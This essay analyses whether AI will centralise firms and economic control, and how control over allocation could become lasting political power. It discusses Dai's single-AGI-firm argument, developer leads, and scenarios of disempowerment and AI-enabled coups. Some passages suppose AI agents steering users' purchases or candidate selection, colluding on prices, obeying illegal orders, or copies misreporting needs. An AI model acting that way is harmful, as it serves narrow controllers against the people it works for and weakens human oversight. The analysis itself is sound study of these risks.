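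Even if the managers could pass on everything they know, the people at headquarters might not have time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés. It gets the coordination gain on those K and nothing from its bargains with the other managers one at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more whenever

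λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is about 1.2. A headquarters that can handle 25 cafés needs a λ of about 4.8, which few businesses could reach. The threshold falls to 2.4 at a capacity of 50 cafés and to 1.2 at 100. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. If the headquarters can handle every café, a larger network also makes centralisation easier, lowering the threshold from 1.6 for two cafés to 1.2 for 100.

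The comparison understates how well a headquarters of limited capacity could do, because it assumes the headquarters must own all 100 cafés or none. A chain that could handle only 25 would buy 25. In their workshop slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe a more gradual change, with more of the local knowledge moving to the centre as K rises. This seems more likely than a sudden switch at 4.8.

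Having people at the centre may keep K low even when they have very good AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models managers who spend some time on each worker they supervise. AI can shrink the routine part of that time towards zero, but some consequential decisions still need a person. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft routine briefs, while an editor still decides whether to run a contested story. If such decisions take 1% of a manager's time per worker, one manager can supervise at most 100 people, however much AI the firm uses. Farach assumed this minimum time and did not measure it. The limit also disappears if the firm lets AI make these decisions, so competition could push firms to take them away from people.

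### What AI changes in the model

In the model, AI makes local knowledge transferable and raises K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's headquarters can now learn from its tills much of what only a local shopkeeper used to know, such as which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. Once headquarters can also have the café's knowledge, the argument for local ownership no longer holds and the 1 + 3α condition applies again.

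A firm can use AI to spread a skill without anyone having to put it into words. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, recall that in 1985 engineers at Matsushita could not get a home bread machine to bake evenly, and that comparing X-rays of its loaves with X-rays of a baker's did not help. A machine-learning system can learn such a skill from examples without being able to explain it. Human skill stays with the person who has it, but a firm can transfer a machine's skill to every branch by copying the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

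The AI company Thinking Machines disagrees. In a statement that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal, the company calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and expects a central AI to have the same trouble as a central planner. The strongest of these objections is that the knowledge is fleeting. A copied skill keeps its value for years, but managers at headquarters need a constant supply of new data to know what customers are asking for this morning, and the people on the spot may have reasons not to provide it.

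On capacity, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles about 60 bits a second. By 2025, AI models could take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search much larger collections for relevant facts. K counts cafés, so these figures don't measure it directly, but AI seems very likely to raise it.

AI could also raise α, which weakens the case for centralisation. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that a franchise often has most of its unspoken knowledge at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work is already in a manual. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage her own stock, and might not need the franchise. In the example with 100 cafés and a headquarters that can handle all of them, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the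 threshold from 1.2 to 1.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can also move outwards, but expect centralisation where coordination matters a lot. The outcome depends on whether AI raises K or α faster, and on who can get the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and thinks competition among AI developers would limit their power over users.

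### Cookies, supermarkets and market shares

Firms moved decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that used forecasts of customer traffic to generate instructions for each shop on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," co-founder Debbi Fields said in 1987. That year Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite. By 1991 a system wrote each Walmart shop's replenishment orders automatically, and managers at the centre chose what every shop would stock.

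These are the most useful cases in the paper because they show decisions moving, not just sales. They also show that a chain can centralise decisions with quite crude software if its products are simple enough. But the cases cover only two firms, both chosen because they centralised.

The broader figures in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper are about size and market share:

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later |
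|---|---|---|
| Retail spending going to retailers with fewer than 100 employees | over 50% (1982) | about 25% (2017) |
| Retail sales and jobs in single-location businesses | about one half (1977) | about one third (2007) |
| Top four firms' share in retail | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (recent) |
| Share of private-equity buyouts that add a firm to one already owned | 43% (2002) | almost 72% (2020) |

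The 40% is probably an average across separate retail industries, so it need not mean that four firms make 40% of all US retail sales. ProMarket reports that the top four firms' average share of each retail industry rose from 30% in the 1990s to above 40% in the 2010s. The top four firms' share has risen less across the US private sector, by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

Trade, mergers and changing tastes could all have contributed to this, so studies that try to isolate the effect of computers are more informative. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used US Census data, covering about 5,000 firms in the latest version. Firms that used more information technology (IT) grew larger and their industries became more concentrated, and statistical methods for separating cause from correlation suggested that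 the effect is likely causal. Sales grew more than employment. The paper's explanation is that IT lets a firm copy its best branch's routines to all the others. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2017) found a similarly strong link between proprietary IT systems and concentration, and Bessen thought these systems explained much of the rise in concentration.

*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, from 1994, found broad evidence linking IT to a shift towards smaller firms in American business. If IT could favour small firms in one period and large ones in the next, its effect on firm size is not fixed, and AI might not continue the recent trend towards larger firms. Most of the later figures also predate language models. Market share doesn't show how centralised a firm's decisions are, since a large chain can still let its managers choose their own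 stock.

### What firms have done with AI so far

Early studies of AI itself suggest that large firms are gaining most. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used employees' résumés to measure how much firms invested in AI. They found that firms that invested more grew faster, and that this growth was concentrated among larger firms and in industries that became more concentrated. They attributed the growth mainly to new products, though, which is a different mechanism from headquarters taking over local decisions.

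The newest data also support this, at least in one industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) links more advanced use of AI to a larger workforce among large technology companies. The advantage of adopting AI first may not last, especially if AI keeps getting cheaper.

There is less evidence on who makes the decisions. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used online résumés to estimate the number of management layers in over 3,100 US public firms, and found that firms had fewer layers after adopting AI. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees say their company cut management layers last year. Neither result shows whether the remaining workers have more freedom. A firm can remove a layer because its staff no longer need supervising, or because software lets one person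 at the top supervise them all.

Earlier technology has moved decisions both towards the centre and away from it. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (2026), Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam studied shared planning software such as Jira at 3,017 US public firms from 2010 to 2019. After adopting it, firms had about 3% fewer managers relative to staff, and their job advertisements mentioned skills for decentralised work 5–7% more often. Gulati and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, in which workers had less autonomy at firms with better communication technology and more at firms with technology that helped them find information themselves. AI both improves communication and helps workers find information, so this history does not clearly predict its effect.

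Within firms, AI use is more common at the top. In a Gallup panel of over 30,000 US employees, Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently by early 2026, about twice the share among staff who manage nobody. But Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers can be using AI at firms that have not adopted it, and that most firms use it to help with tasks. None of these studies directly tests Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, which would require following particular decisions, such as who sets a shop's prices, before and after a firm adopts AI.

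### Reasons for decisions to stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better at rare cases, where an AI has little data to learn from, and at reading faces and voices. They reply that they are asking about AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, which rules out these advantages. The reply seems right for superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to a firm that centralises too early, with an AI that handles common cases well and rare ones badly.

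Some decisions also have to be made locally because signals take time to travel. A trading program may have to respond in milliseconds, and a rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that an economy with these exceptions could still be far more centralised than today's. They could also have argued that control can stay at the centre when delay forces decisions to be made locally. A rover decides which rock to drive around, but mission control chose its goals and can send it new ones.

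Contracts between machines would be incomplete too, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, so separate AI agents might need control rights of their own. Against this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which a single AI agent did better than a group of agents working together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue nearly the opposite from some of the same evidence, including failure rates of 41–87% for groups of agents on various tasks. In their model, poor coordination among AI agents keeps AI-run firms small, and firms could grow without limit only if coordination improved enough. Their argument is more convincing for a large business, because although a single agent can replace a team on one project, a headquarters running thousands of branches would probably need many copies working at once, and they would have to coordinate.

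The remaining forces are law and preference. Merger control can stop firms combining, privacy rules can stop them pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also prefer a human judge, coach or therapist. In their slides, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson treat the legal limits as a matter for politics more than economics. This is reasonable in an economic model, but it means the prediction of more centralisation assumes that the law does not intervene.

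They add that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, when conditions change faster than a central system can learn them. The arrival of very capable AI would presumably bring such a period, so centralisation could stall or reverse for a while before resuming.

### Who receives the gain

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rank arrangements by the total surplus they produce, which says nothing about how the parties share it. Their own bargaining rule shows how much the shares can change. Suppose one manager alone with her own café makes £10,000 a year, a manager and the headquarters with one café make £50,000, a manager and the headquarters with both cafés make £80,000, and all three together make £160,000. Hold everyone's effort fixed, so that the total stays the same:

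| Arrangement | Each manager | Headquarters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers own the cafés | £50,000 | £60,000 | £160,000 |
| Headquarters owns them but needs the managers | £40,000 | £80,000 | £160,000 |
| Headquarters owns them and its AI can run them alone | £0 | £160,000 | £160,000 |

Managers who owned their cafés could demand a good price before giving them up, and the model assumes that all three parties agree on the owner at the start. But employees who never owned a café have no café to sell. They can bargain only because the headquarters needs them, and the AI removes that need.

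The surplus also covers only the people inside the business. If central ownership leaves a town with one café chain and coffee costs twice as much, the calculation leaves out the customers' loss. The managers have no rival headquarters to join. Headquarters can use its power only to drive a harder bargain, so the model leaves out the possibility that it breaks its promises, favours its friends or closes a café because the manager complained.

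Centralisation may also make itself harder to reverse. A manager who only carries out instructions has little reason to learn what her neighbourhood likes, and Hitzig and Brynjolfsson warn of a cycle in which centralisation and falling human skill reinforce each other. In the model, lost skill would mean a lower α. With two cafés, if α fell from 0.2 to zero, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 1, and any gain from coordination would justify central ownership.

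## Could one firm or one AI come to run most of an economy?

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the headquarters can take over its own cafés but has no reason to buy the dairy, the bus company or the bank. One firm could run most of an economy only if unrelated businesses also gained by joining it. In 1937 Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production if organising work inside a firm saves money. His answer depends on how well people can manage one another, and AI could change that.

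### Why firms stop growing

Transaction costs are the costs of using a market, on top of the price. A bakery whose van breaks down has to find out what local garages charge, agree terms with one and check the repair. If its vans break down every week, the bakery may be better off employing a mechanic. One employment contract then replaces fifty repair contracts, because the mechanic agrees, within limits, to fix whatever the manager asks.

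Doing things in-house costs money too, and Coase expected each additional transaction to cost more to organise as a firm grew. Managers become overstretched and put more of the firm's staff and materials to the wrong use. This happens sooner if the firm's activities are far apart or very different, or if prices keep changing. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

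Monopoly profits give every firm a motive to keep expanding, so something must be limiting how large firms grow. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these limits seem to come from human nature. People cannot pass on everything they know, and most dislike work, so someone has to supervise them. AI agents, however, can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

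### Dai's argument for a single firm

The computer engineer Wei Dai had already taken this idea much further. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Many industries have economies of scale. Large producers can spread fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies in different industries could gain by merging.
2. Companies still stop growing at some size, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Much of that cost comes from agency problems.
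3. Copies of one AGI, all aligned to the same chief executive, would share the same aims. They could ask each other for information and believe the answers.
4. A company staffed by such copies would avoid almost all the costs that come from conflicting aims, so it could grow much larger than any company today.
5. A country that put all its productive resources under one AGI could outcompete countries that refused to.

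Judging only by output, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

When one monopoly supplies another, merging can raise their combined profit. Suppose one company owns every mill and another owns every bakery. Nobody buys a loaf at £1, and each penny off the price sells another thousand loaves. The flour for a loaf costs the mill 20p to make, and baking adds no cost. The mill earns most by charging 60p for the flour, and the bakery then earns most by charging 80p for the loaf. They sell 20,000 loaves and make £12,000 between them. If they merge, the mill can supply flour at its cost of 20p. The most profitable price for a loaf falls to 60p, and the merged company sells 40,000 loaves and makes £16,000. Today, the added cost of managing mills and bakeries together could easily use up the extra £4,000. Dai claims that copies of one AI would have hardly any such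 costs.

Competing mills and bakeries, however, would have sold 80,000 loaves at 20p. The merger helps customers only because both industries were already monopolies. The merged company keeps its price at 60p because it does not know what each customer would pay. It would sell a loaf for 30p to someone who would pay no more, if other customers didn't then ask for the same price. In the comments on the post, Dai describes this problem and says that all such inefficiencies would disappear if a single AGI controlled the whole economy. But customers would still have a reason to hide what they would pay, even if every copy inside the company were honest.

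The third step also needs more than copying. Copies start with the same weights, but a company will give them different jobs. According to Hadfield and Koh, developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and cannot be sure what a trained agent is really optimising. A copy whose goal is one branch's sales has the same reason as a human manager to exaggerate what the branch needs. Dai avoids this problem by assuming that every copy serves the chief executive. That would be true only if the company got alignment right, and every copy would share any mistake.

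Much of this argument is older than Dai's post. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI could avoid many of the agency problems of human organisations because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software copies of human brains and argues that competition would favour groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Dai thinks AGI could go further. People's minds differ in values as well as talents, so a group that gives each job to the best mind for it ends up with members who want different things. A copy of an AGI could specialise and probably keep the original's aims.

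### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In the post's comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told Dai that the argument was "quite compelling" for human-level AGI that does what its operators intend, but doubted that conflicting aims were the main thing that slows large companies down. In Shah's experience, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily. Honest copies would still have to keep each other informed, and might have different skills.

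Dai replied that a merged company can let its divisions work like separate companies, an arrangement the economist Robin Hanson had described. The chief executive steps in only occasionally, when coordination would bring a gain such as cheaper flour, so the divisions need to communicate little more than separate companies do. Shah objected that divisions of one company survive or fail together, so nobody learns which of them would have survived alone. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. But Shah had imagined each division as a monopoly, in which case the company would have no other supplier if it closed one.

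Shah came to accept that agency problems are significantly larger than the other difficulties. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had also said that people with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai's reply works better for AI than for people. A human division head knows that headquarters may take the gains, whatever it has promised, and so makes less effort, whereas an AI copy need not care who gets them. But losing the comparison between rival firms could be a large loss, though Shah guessed it would be small. If one company runs every bakery, its accounts show whether baking makes money, but not whether somebody else could have done it better.

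They also disagreed about the law. Shah expected existing institutions to keep preventing companies from becoming too powerful. Dai pointed out that the law forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to "tend to create a monopoly". If a company that owns every mill buys a company that owns every bus, the merger doesn't reduce competition in either market, because neither had any. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would still apply, though neither claimed to be an expert. Legislators could extend the law to cover such mergers, but that wouldn't stop a company from starting its own bus service.

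Dai doubted that countries would keep such limits for long, because they restrain big companies partly to avoid the inefficiency of monopolies, and AI could make monopolies the more efficient option. Shah asked what countries compete on, since a country with a less efficient economy doesn't vanish. Without a war, Shah argued, governments would drop the limits only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, came across this argument and were confident enough to act on it. Dai agreed that the model was too simple and suggested other pressures. Authoritarian governments already lean towards centralisation, some countries have weak laws against it, and both leaders and voters want military power and prestige. Dai thought countries that resisted would survive but might gradually lose influence.

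Dai cited as a precedent the support for central planning among many people in the West when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform theirs. Dai admitted that this example is also a warning about predicting the future from theory. Western countries mostly kept their markets through decades of military rivalry, so the pressure to copy a rival's system does not always lead countries to adopt it, at least when the rival's advantage is in doubt.

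Shah concluded that a government the people no longer control is a greater danger than a company. A government would not need to outcompete other businesses or get around merger law, because it could take over those businesses and change the law.

### Cheaper dealings between firms

Dai's argument is about costs inside the firm. Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. If the telephone made it easier to run a large firm, but made dealing with outsiders even easier, firms would get smaller.

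Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent can ask two hundred garages for a quote in the time a person takes to ask one. If a bakery can find a fair price for any van repair within minutes, it has less reason to employ a mechanic. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. They do not predict that firms will shrink, and they leave superintelligence out of their analysis.

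The internet pushed firms towards buying more from outsiders. *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, a 2026 essay by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, gives payroll as an example. In 1937 a factory could pay its workers most easily through its own payroll office, but by 2007 it could find and monitor a contractor online. Smith cites a study by Bergeaud and others, who found that after French firms got broadband, they spent more on outsourcing and employed a narrower range of occupations. A reader's comment on Noahpinion describes similar results from Forman and McElheran (2025), who used Census data on US manufacturing. As firms adopted the internet, they transferred less output between their own units. The change was largest in firms that already supplied both their own units and outside customers.

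Smith also reports that new companies built around AI have about 25% fewer employees than their peers. This is weak evidence that firms are getting smaller, because a company with ten employees could have ten thousand AI agents. Outsourcing doesn't prevent concentration, since a supermarket chain can hand its payroll to a contractor and still double its share of the grocery market.

The same essay then makes a case for larger firms. AI also produces false information, and the BBC has reported on foreign companies that use AI-generated images and invented histories to pose as family-run British businesses. Avoiding them may require a lot of expensive checking by a buyer's AI. AI agents may also behave differently from one month to the next, so a supplier that passed the checks in January might need checking again in March. A company can decide when to change versions of its own agents, but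 not of a supplier's. Noahpinion predicts a vast number of one-person businesses in trades where long-term trust matters little, and a few enormous companies elsewhere.

Coase's rule shows why both predictions are possible. In this invented example, a firm keeps adding transactions until the next one would cost as much inside as outside:

| Case | Cost of buying outside | Cost of the nth transaction inside | Where the firm stops |
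|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £100 | n × 10p | 1,000 transactions |
| Both costs fall by 90% | £10 | n × 1p | 1,000 |
| Outside falls by 90%, inside by 50% | £10 | n × 5p | 200 |
| Outside falls by 90%, inside by 99% | £10 | n × 0.1p | 10,000 |
| Outside falls by 90%, inside stops rising with size | £10 | £5 | No limit |

The firm grows only if AI reduces inside costs faster than outside costs. Dai's claim corresponds to the bottom row, where the millionth transaction costs no more to organise than the first. In that case, even a small difference between inside and outside costs determines whether the firm does everything itself or nothing. If buying outside cost £4 instead of £10, the firm would have no reason to do anything itself. The change could also come suddenly. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models firms that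 can merge, split up or acquire new capabilities. As Hadfield and Koh describe the result, once it becomes cheap enough to keep different capabilities in one firm, and different markets start to value the same ones, the economy jumps from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries.

Very capable AI could remove much of the difference between dealings within a firm and dealings between firms. Hadfield and Koh discuss programs that can read each other's code, which in theory lets them commit to cooperating where people would usually cheat. If the mill's AI could verify that the bakery's AI would stick to a deal, the two companies could agree on flour at 20p and split the gain without merging. Firm size might then depend on minor factors such as tax. Coase noted that a sales tax applies when one firm buys from another but not when it does the work itself, which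 encourages firms to grow.

### Many firms using a few models

Control could also become concentrated while every firm stays small. The hundred bakers with one software operator kept their shops and market shares, and the same could happen across an economy if most firms and shoppers relied on a few AI models. No firms would merge, so a merger authority would have nothing to review.

Personal agents that shop for people are an early version of this. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. Hadfield and Koh write that it could use a web browser much as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Later that year, Shahidi and colleagues wrote that agents could already shop and negotiate, though imperfectly.

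Small changes to a popular agent could move a lot of money. If 10 million people each spent $50 a week through one agent, and its developer changed it to favour certain sellers in one purchase out of twenty, about $25 million a week would go to different businesses. Each user would notice, at most, an occasional change of brand. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a shop or platform provides, and warn that a platform's own agent may steer people towards what suits the platform. An agent that works across many shops can compare them, but most people would still have to get it from some company. If agent providers need to build their own models to succeed, Shahidi and colleagues expect the market for agents to become as concentrated as the market for models.

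Sellers may share models too. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer could sell competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high, so the shops would in effect collude without talking to each other. They cite evidence that pricing algorithms have already had this kind of effect at German petrol stations and in experiments.

Shared models also cause unintended problems. Suppose a million shopping agents each estimate how much their owners want to spend on food, and each is typically off by £10. If the mistakes are independent, most of them cancel, and total demand is typically off by about £10,000. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake, it is off by £10 million. Farmers would then be responding to prices that reflect a fault in the model rather than what people want to eat. Hadfield and Koh compare this risk to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading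 probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

A developer gains control only if it can change what the copies do and users find it hard to leave. Shared mistakes among the copies are not enough. A firm that uses an AI model to answer customers' emails can probably switch to another in days. A personal agent that has spent three years learning what its owner likes may be harder to leave, especially if the developer does not let users transfer that record.

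### Could one developer pull far enough ahead?

Competition among developers limits what any of them can demand. But an anonymous LessWrong post, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, argues that competing would eventually eliminate competition, even if everyone got the same powerful AI on the same day. In its scenario, everyone with money tells an agent to earn the highest possible return. Some agents are lucky early on, and the fastest-growing one reinvests its profits, buys or outspends its rivals, and copies itself to stay manageable as it grows. Eventually one conglomerate owns everything worth owning, and its many shareholders hold very unequal stakes.

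Luck alone would not be enough for one firm to come to run most of an economy. If two firms both grow at 10% a year, their relative sizes stay the same, even if one starts out much larger. If one grows at 12% and the other at 10%, the first takes nearly forty years to double its size relative to the second. The argument therefore works only if large firms keep earning higher returns than small ones. That could happen in industries such as chipmaking, the post's example, where a newcomer needs enormous capital and years of experience. But according to the post, smart agents are also likely to reach similar conclusions about which investments are good, and this would tend to bring their returns together.

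The post gives a better reason for one firm to pull ahead, which is that AI developers get the best models first. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that AI already substantially accelerates the company's work on the next generation of AI. A developer with a large enough lead might stop renting out its best model and use it to enter other industries.

AI's help with research would widen a firm's lead only if its rivals got less of that help. A rival whose own models are nearly as good should get nearly as much help, so a small lead would at first grow slowly, if at all.

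So far no developer has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and developers some way behind them give their models away. A free model may well be good enough to handle a bakery's orders and staff rota, but it might not be good enough to negotiate against someone who has a better one. Bargaining experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite found large differences between AI agents in the deals they got.

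Downloadable models also limit control directly, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw a copy that runs on somebody else's computers. Hadfield and Koh point out that users can modify their copies. But if most firms used the same model unmodified, they would still share its mistakes. The supply of downloadable models depends on developers continuing to release models close to the best ones, and they may stop if a model becomes valuable or dangerous enough.

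How much a lead matters depends on how fast the economy grows. In an economy that grows at 3% a year, a six-month head start gives a firm only about 1.5% more growth than its rivals. In a passage that Dai quotes, Shulman considers economies that double in weeks. If a firm doubled in size every four weeks, a six-month head start would make it about ninety times as large as an equally fast rival. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and factories, mines and power stations take time to build. But a lead of a few months among AI developers is harmless only if growth stays much slower than a doubling every four weeks.

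## How could control over allocation become lasting power?

Britain's electricity system operator tells power stations minute by minute to produce more or less. It therefore allocates something every household needs, but it does not rule Britain. The government owns it, a regulator sets the terms it operates under, and its engineers would probably refuse an order to black out a town because of how it voted. An AI that allocated goods would give someone lasting power only if restraints like these failed.

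Six changes could make the checks on an allocator's power fail. Other people come to depend on the allocator. It becomes able to cut off some of them while still supplying the rest. Workers lose the power to strike or refuse. Rulers need fewer people to carry out their orders. Public revenue comes from AI profits instead of wages. Whoever holds control rewrites the rules. The changes could come in a different order, and each depends on a different AI capability.

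### The Ukrainian famine

Writing in Diplomatic Courier in 2023, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that AI could do all the calculation and data collection that markets do. Even if it could, he thought, the power of a central authority would be a major concern. His example is the famine of the early 1930s, which he says killed five million Ukrainians, though many historians' estimates are nearer four million. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, so a better planning system would have helped him find more. He did this for political reasons and possibly out of a desire to devastate Ukraine.

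The Soviet authorities also chose whom to cut off. In late 1932 they blacklisted villages that had missed their grain quotas and stopped sending them manufactured goods. In January 1933 they barred peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. All this took many people. Brigades went from house to house searching for grain, and police turned peasants back at railway stations.

The famine shows what a ruler can do with control over allocation, but not how someone could use that control to gain power. Stalin already commanded the party and the police before he took over the farms. An AI company would start with control over allocation and would still have to acquire political and coercive power.

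### Dependence and selective withholding

Suppose each of the hundred bakers who share one software operator earns £1,000 a week and pays the operator £50. One of them complains about the fee, and the operator closes her account. The operator loses £50 a week, or 1% of its revenue, while she may lose all her income until she finds another way to order flour. If all hundred stopped paying at once, the operator would lose all its revenue. So it has power over each baker only while she has no good alternative and the bakers do not act together.

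The bakers would depend on the operator's AI this much only if it were far better than anything else they could get, or if they were slow to switch. Rival suppliers would end this dependence, and so would free models that are nearly as good. Amazon, Microsoft or Google can already close a cloud customer's account, but the customer can usually move to one of the other two.

To withhold supplies selectively, the allocator must be able to tell its customers apart and stop them from passing supplies to anyone it has cut off. A company that runs a model on its own machines can cut off one user in seconds, but it can't switch off a copy that somebody has downloaded. Flour is harder to withhold than access to a hosted model, because a neighbour can order an extra sack and share it. An AI that sees every order might notice that the neighbour is buying more flour than she uses.

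Police forces and armies could become dependent too. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares AI to cars, which the police need to catch criminals who have them. Similarly, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, and software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers' AI can exploit them. If one company's AI were far ahead of the others, only that company's AI could provide this protection.

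### Strikes and Myerson's "networkers"

A strike works because it costs the employer money. If a depot's drivers deliver £1 million of goods a day, a strike by all of them holds up the full £1 million. If driverless lorries can deliver 90% of those goods, the strike holds up only £100,000. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose leverage in this way. But this requires AI that can do the strikers' own work at short notice, and a lot of work is physical. An AI that could only process information might replace the depot's dispatchers and leave the drivers with as much bargaining power as before.

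In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) distinguishes networkers from caretakers. Networkers could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic. They received text, data and images, applied what they knew, and sent out new text or data to guide other people. Caretakers had to go out to work because they looked after something local. Many networkers had well-paid jobs guiding the decisions of large organisations, so they staffed the networks that allocate the world's resources. Myerson argues that generative AI could, in principle, learn any networker's job from enough examples of experts doing it.

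In Myerson's account, motors replaced human muscles, while electric circuits made human brains more useful by carrying information over long distances. During the 20th century a growing share of people worked in information networks, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have contributed to the spread of democracy. AI, by contrast, substitutes for brains, so it could push people back towards looking after local things. It would also make administration cheaper. Myerson expects this to lead to larger organisations directed by fewer people.

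The "fewer people" part of this prediction is better supported than "larger organisations". If AI does the administrative work, an organisation of a given size almost certainly needs fewer administrators. But by Coase's rule, the organisation grows only if AI reduces the cost of managing work faster than the cost of buying it from outsiders. Myerson's worry about democracy applies even if organisations don't grow. A ministry that goes from 5,000 officials to 50 while keeping the same duties loses 4,950 people who might have questioned an instruction, delayed it or told a journalist.

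### Rulers who need fewer people

Running Amazon, invading a country or launching a coup currently requires many willing people, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought told 80,000 Hours in an interview. That limits how far a plan can depart from what most people will tolerate. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. If the government badly harms the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. The grain searches in Ukraine needed thousands of searchers, any of whom could have deliberately overlooked grain. A government with capable enough robots might need only a few dozen people to conduct the same searches.

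To replace human officers, a ruler would need machines that can patrol, search and arrest in ordinary streets and houses, and an AI that obeys even illegal orders. If developers had trained the AI to follow the law, it might refuse more unlawful orders than human officers do, which would leave the ruler worse off. The ruler would still depend on whoever could retrain or repair it.

### When governments live on AI profits

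Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%, and that AI then triples the size of the economy while wages fall:

| | Wages | Profits | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Wages' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| After AI | 15 | 285 | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

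Before AI, a government that let its workers become ill, uneducated or angry would lose much of its revenue. It would lose more than the 60% in the table, because profits also depend on workers. After AI, it could lose every worker's taxes with little effect on its total revenue.

Political scientists call countries that live on income such as oil revenue, instead of taxing their citizens, "rentier states". Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments depend less on their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where governments needed educated workers and so invested in schools, which they believe helped bring democracy two generations later. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison and argue that powerful people lose their reason to invest in others once they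 no longer need their work.

The evidence behind the oil analogy is mixed. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth hinders democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data covering many decades, found no general link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. AI could have a stronger effect than oil, though, because it could replace the soldiers and clerks that oil-funded governments still need to employ.

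This change requires AI to earn most of an economy's income and the government to be able to tax that income. Many governments might not be able to. If a country's workers lose their jobs to an AI that a foreign company runs from abroad, the government may have neither their wages nor the company's profits to tax, and would then be a dependant itself.

### Rewriting the rules

Changing the law requires less from AI than any of the other steps. Kulveit and colleagues note that the tobacco industry used money and advertising to influence policy and public attitudes for decades. AI could add to such influence if politicians relied on it for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In a scenario Hadshar describes, the United States still holds elections, but political parties use AI systems from big technology companies to choose their candidates, and the systems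 favour candidates who approve of those companies. The candidates then compete over who will offer the most generous state handouts.

For this to work, most parties or voters must rely on a few models, and the bias must be difficult to detect. AI could also make new rules last longer. A dictator's death often starts a struggle over who comes next, and his officials may want something different. An AI would keep enforcing the same instructions until someone able to change them did so.

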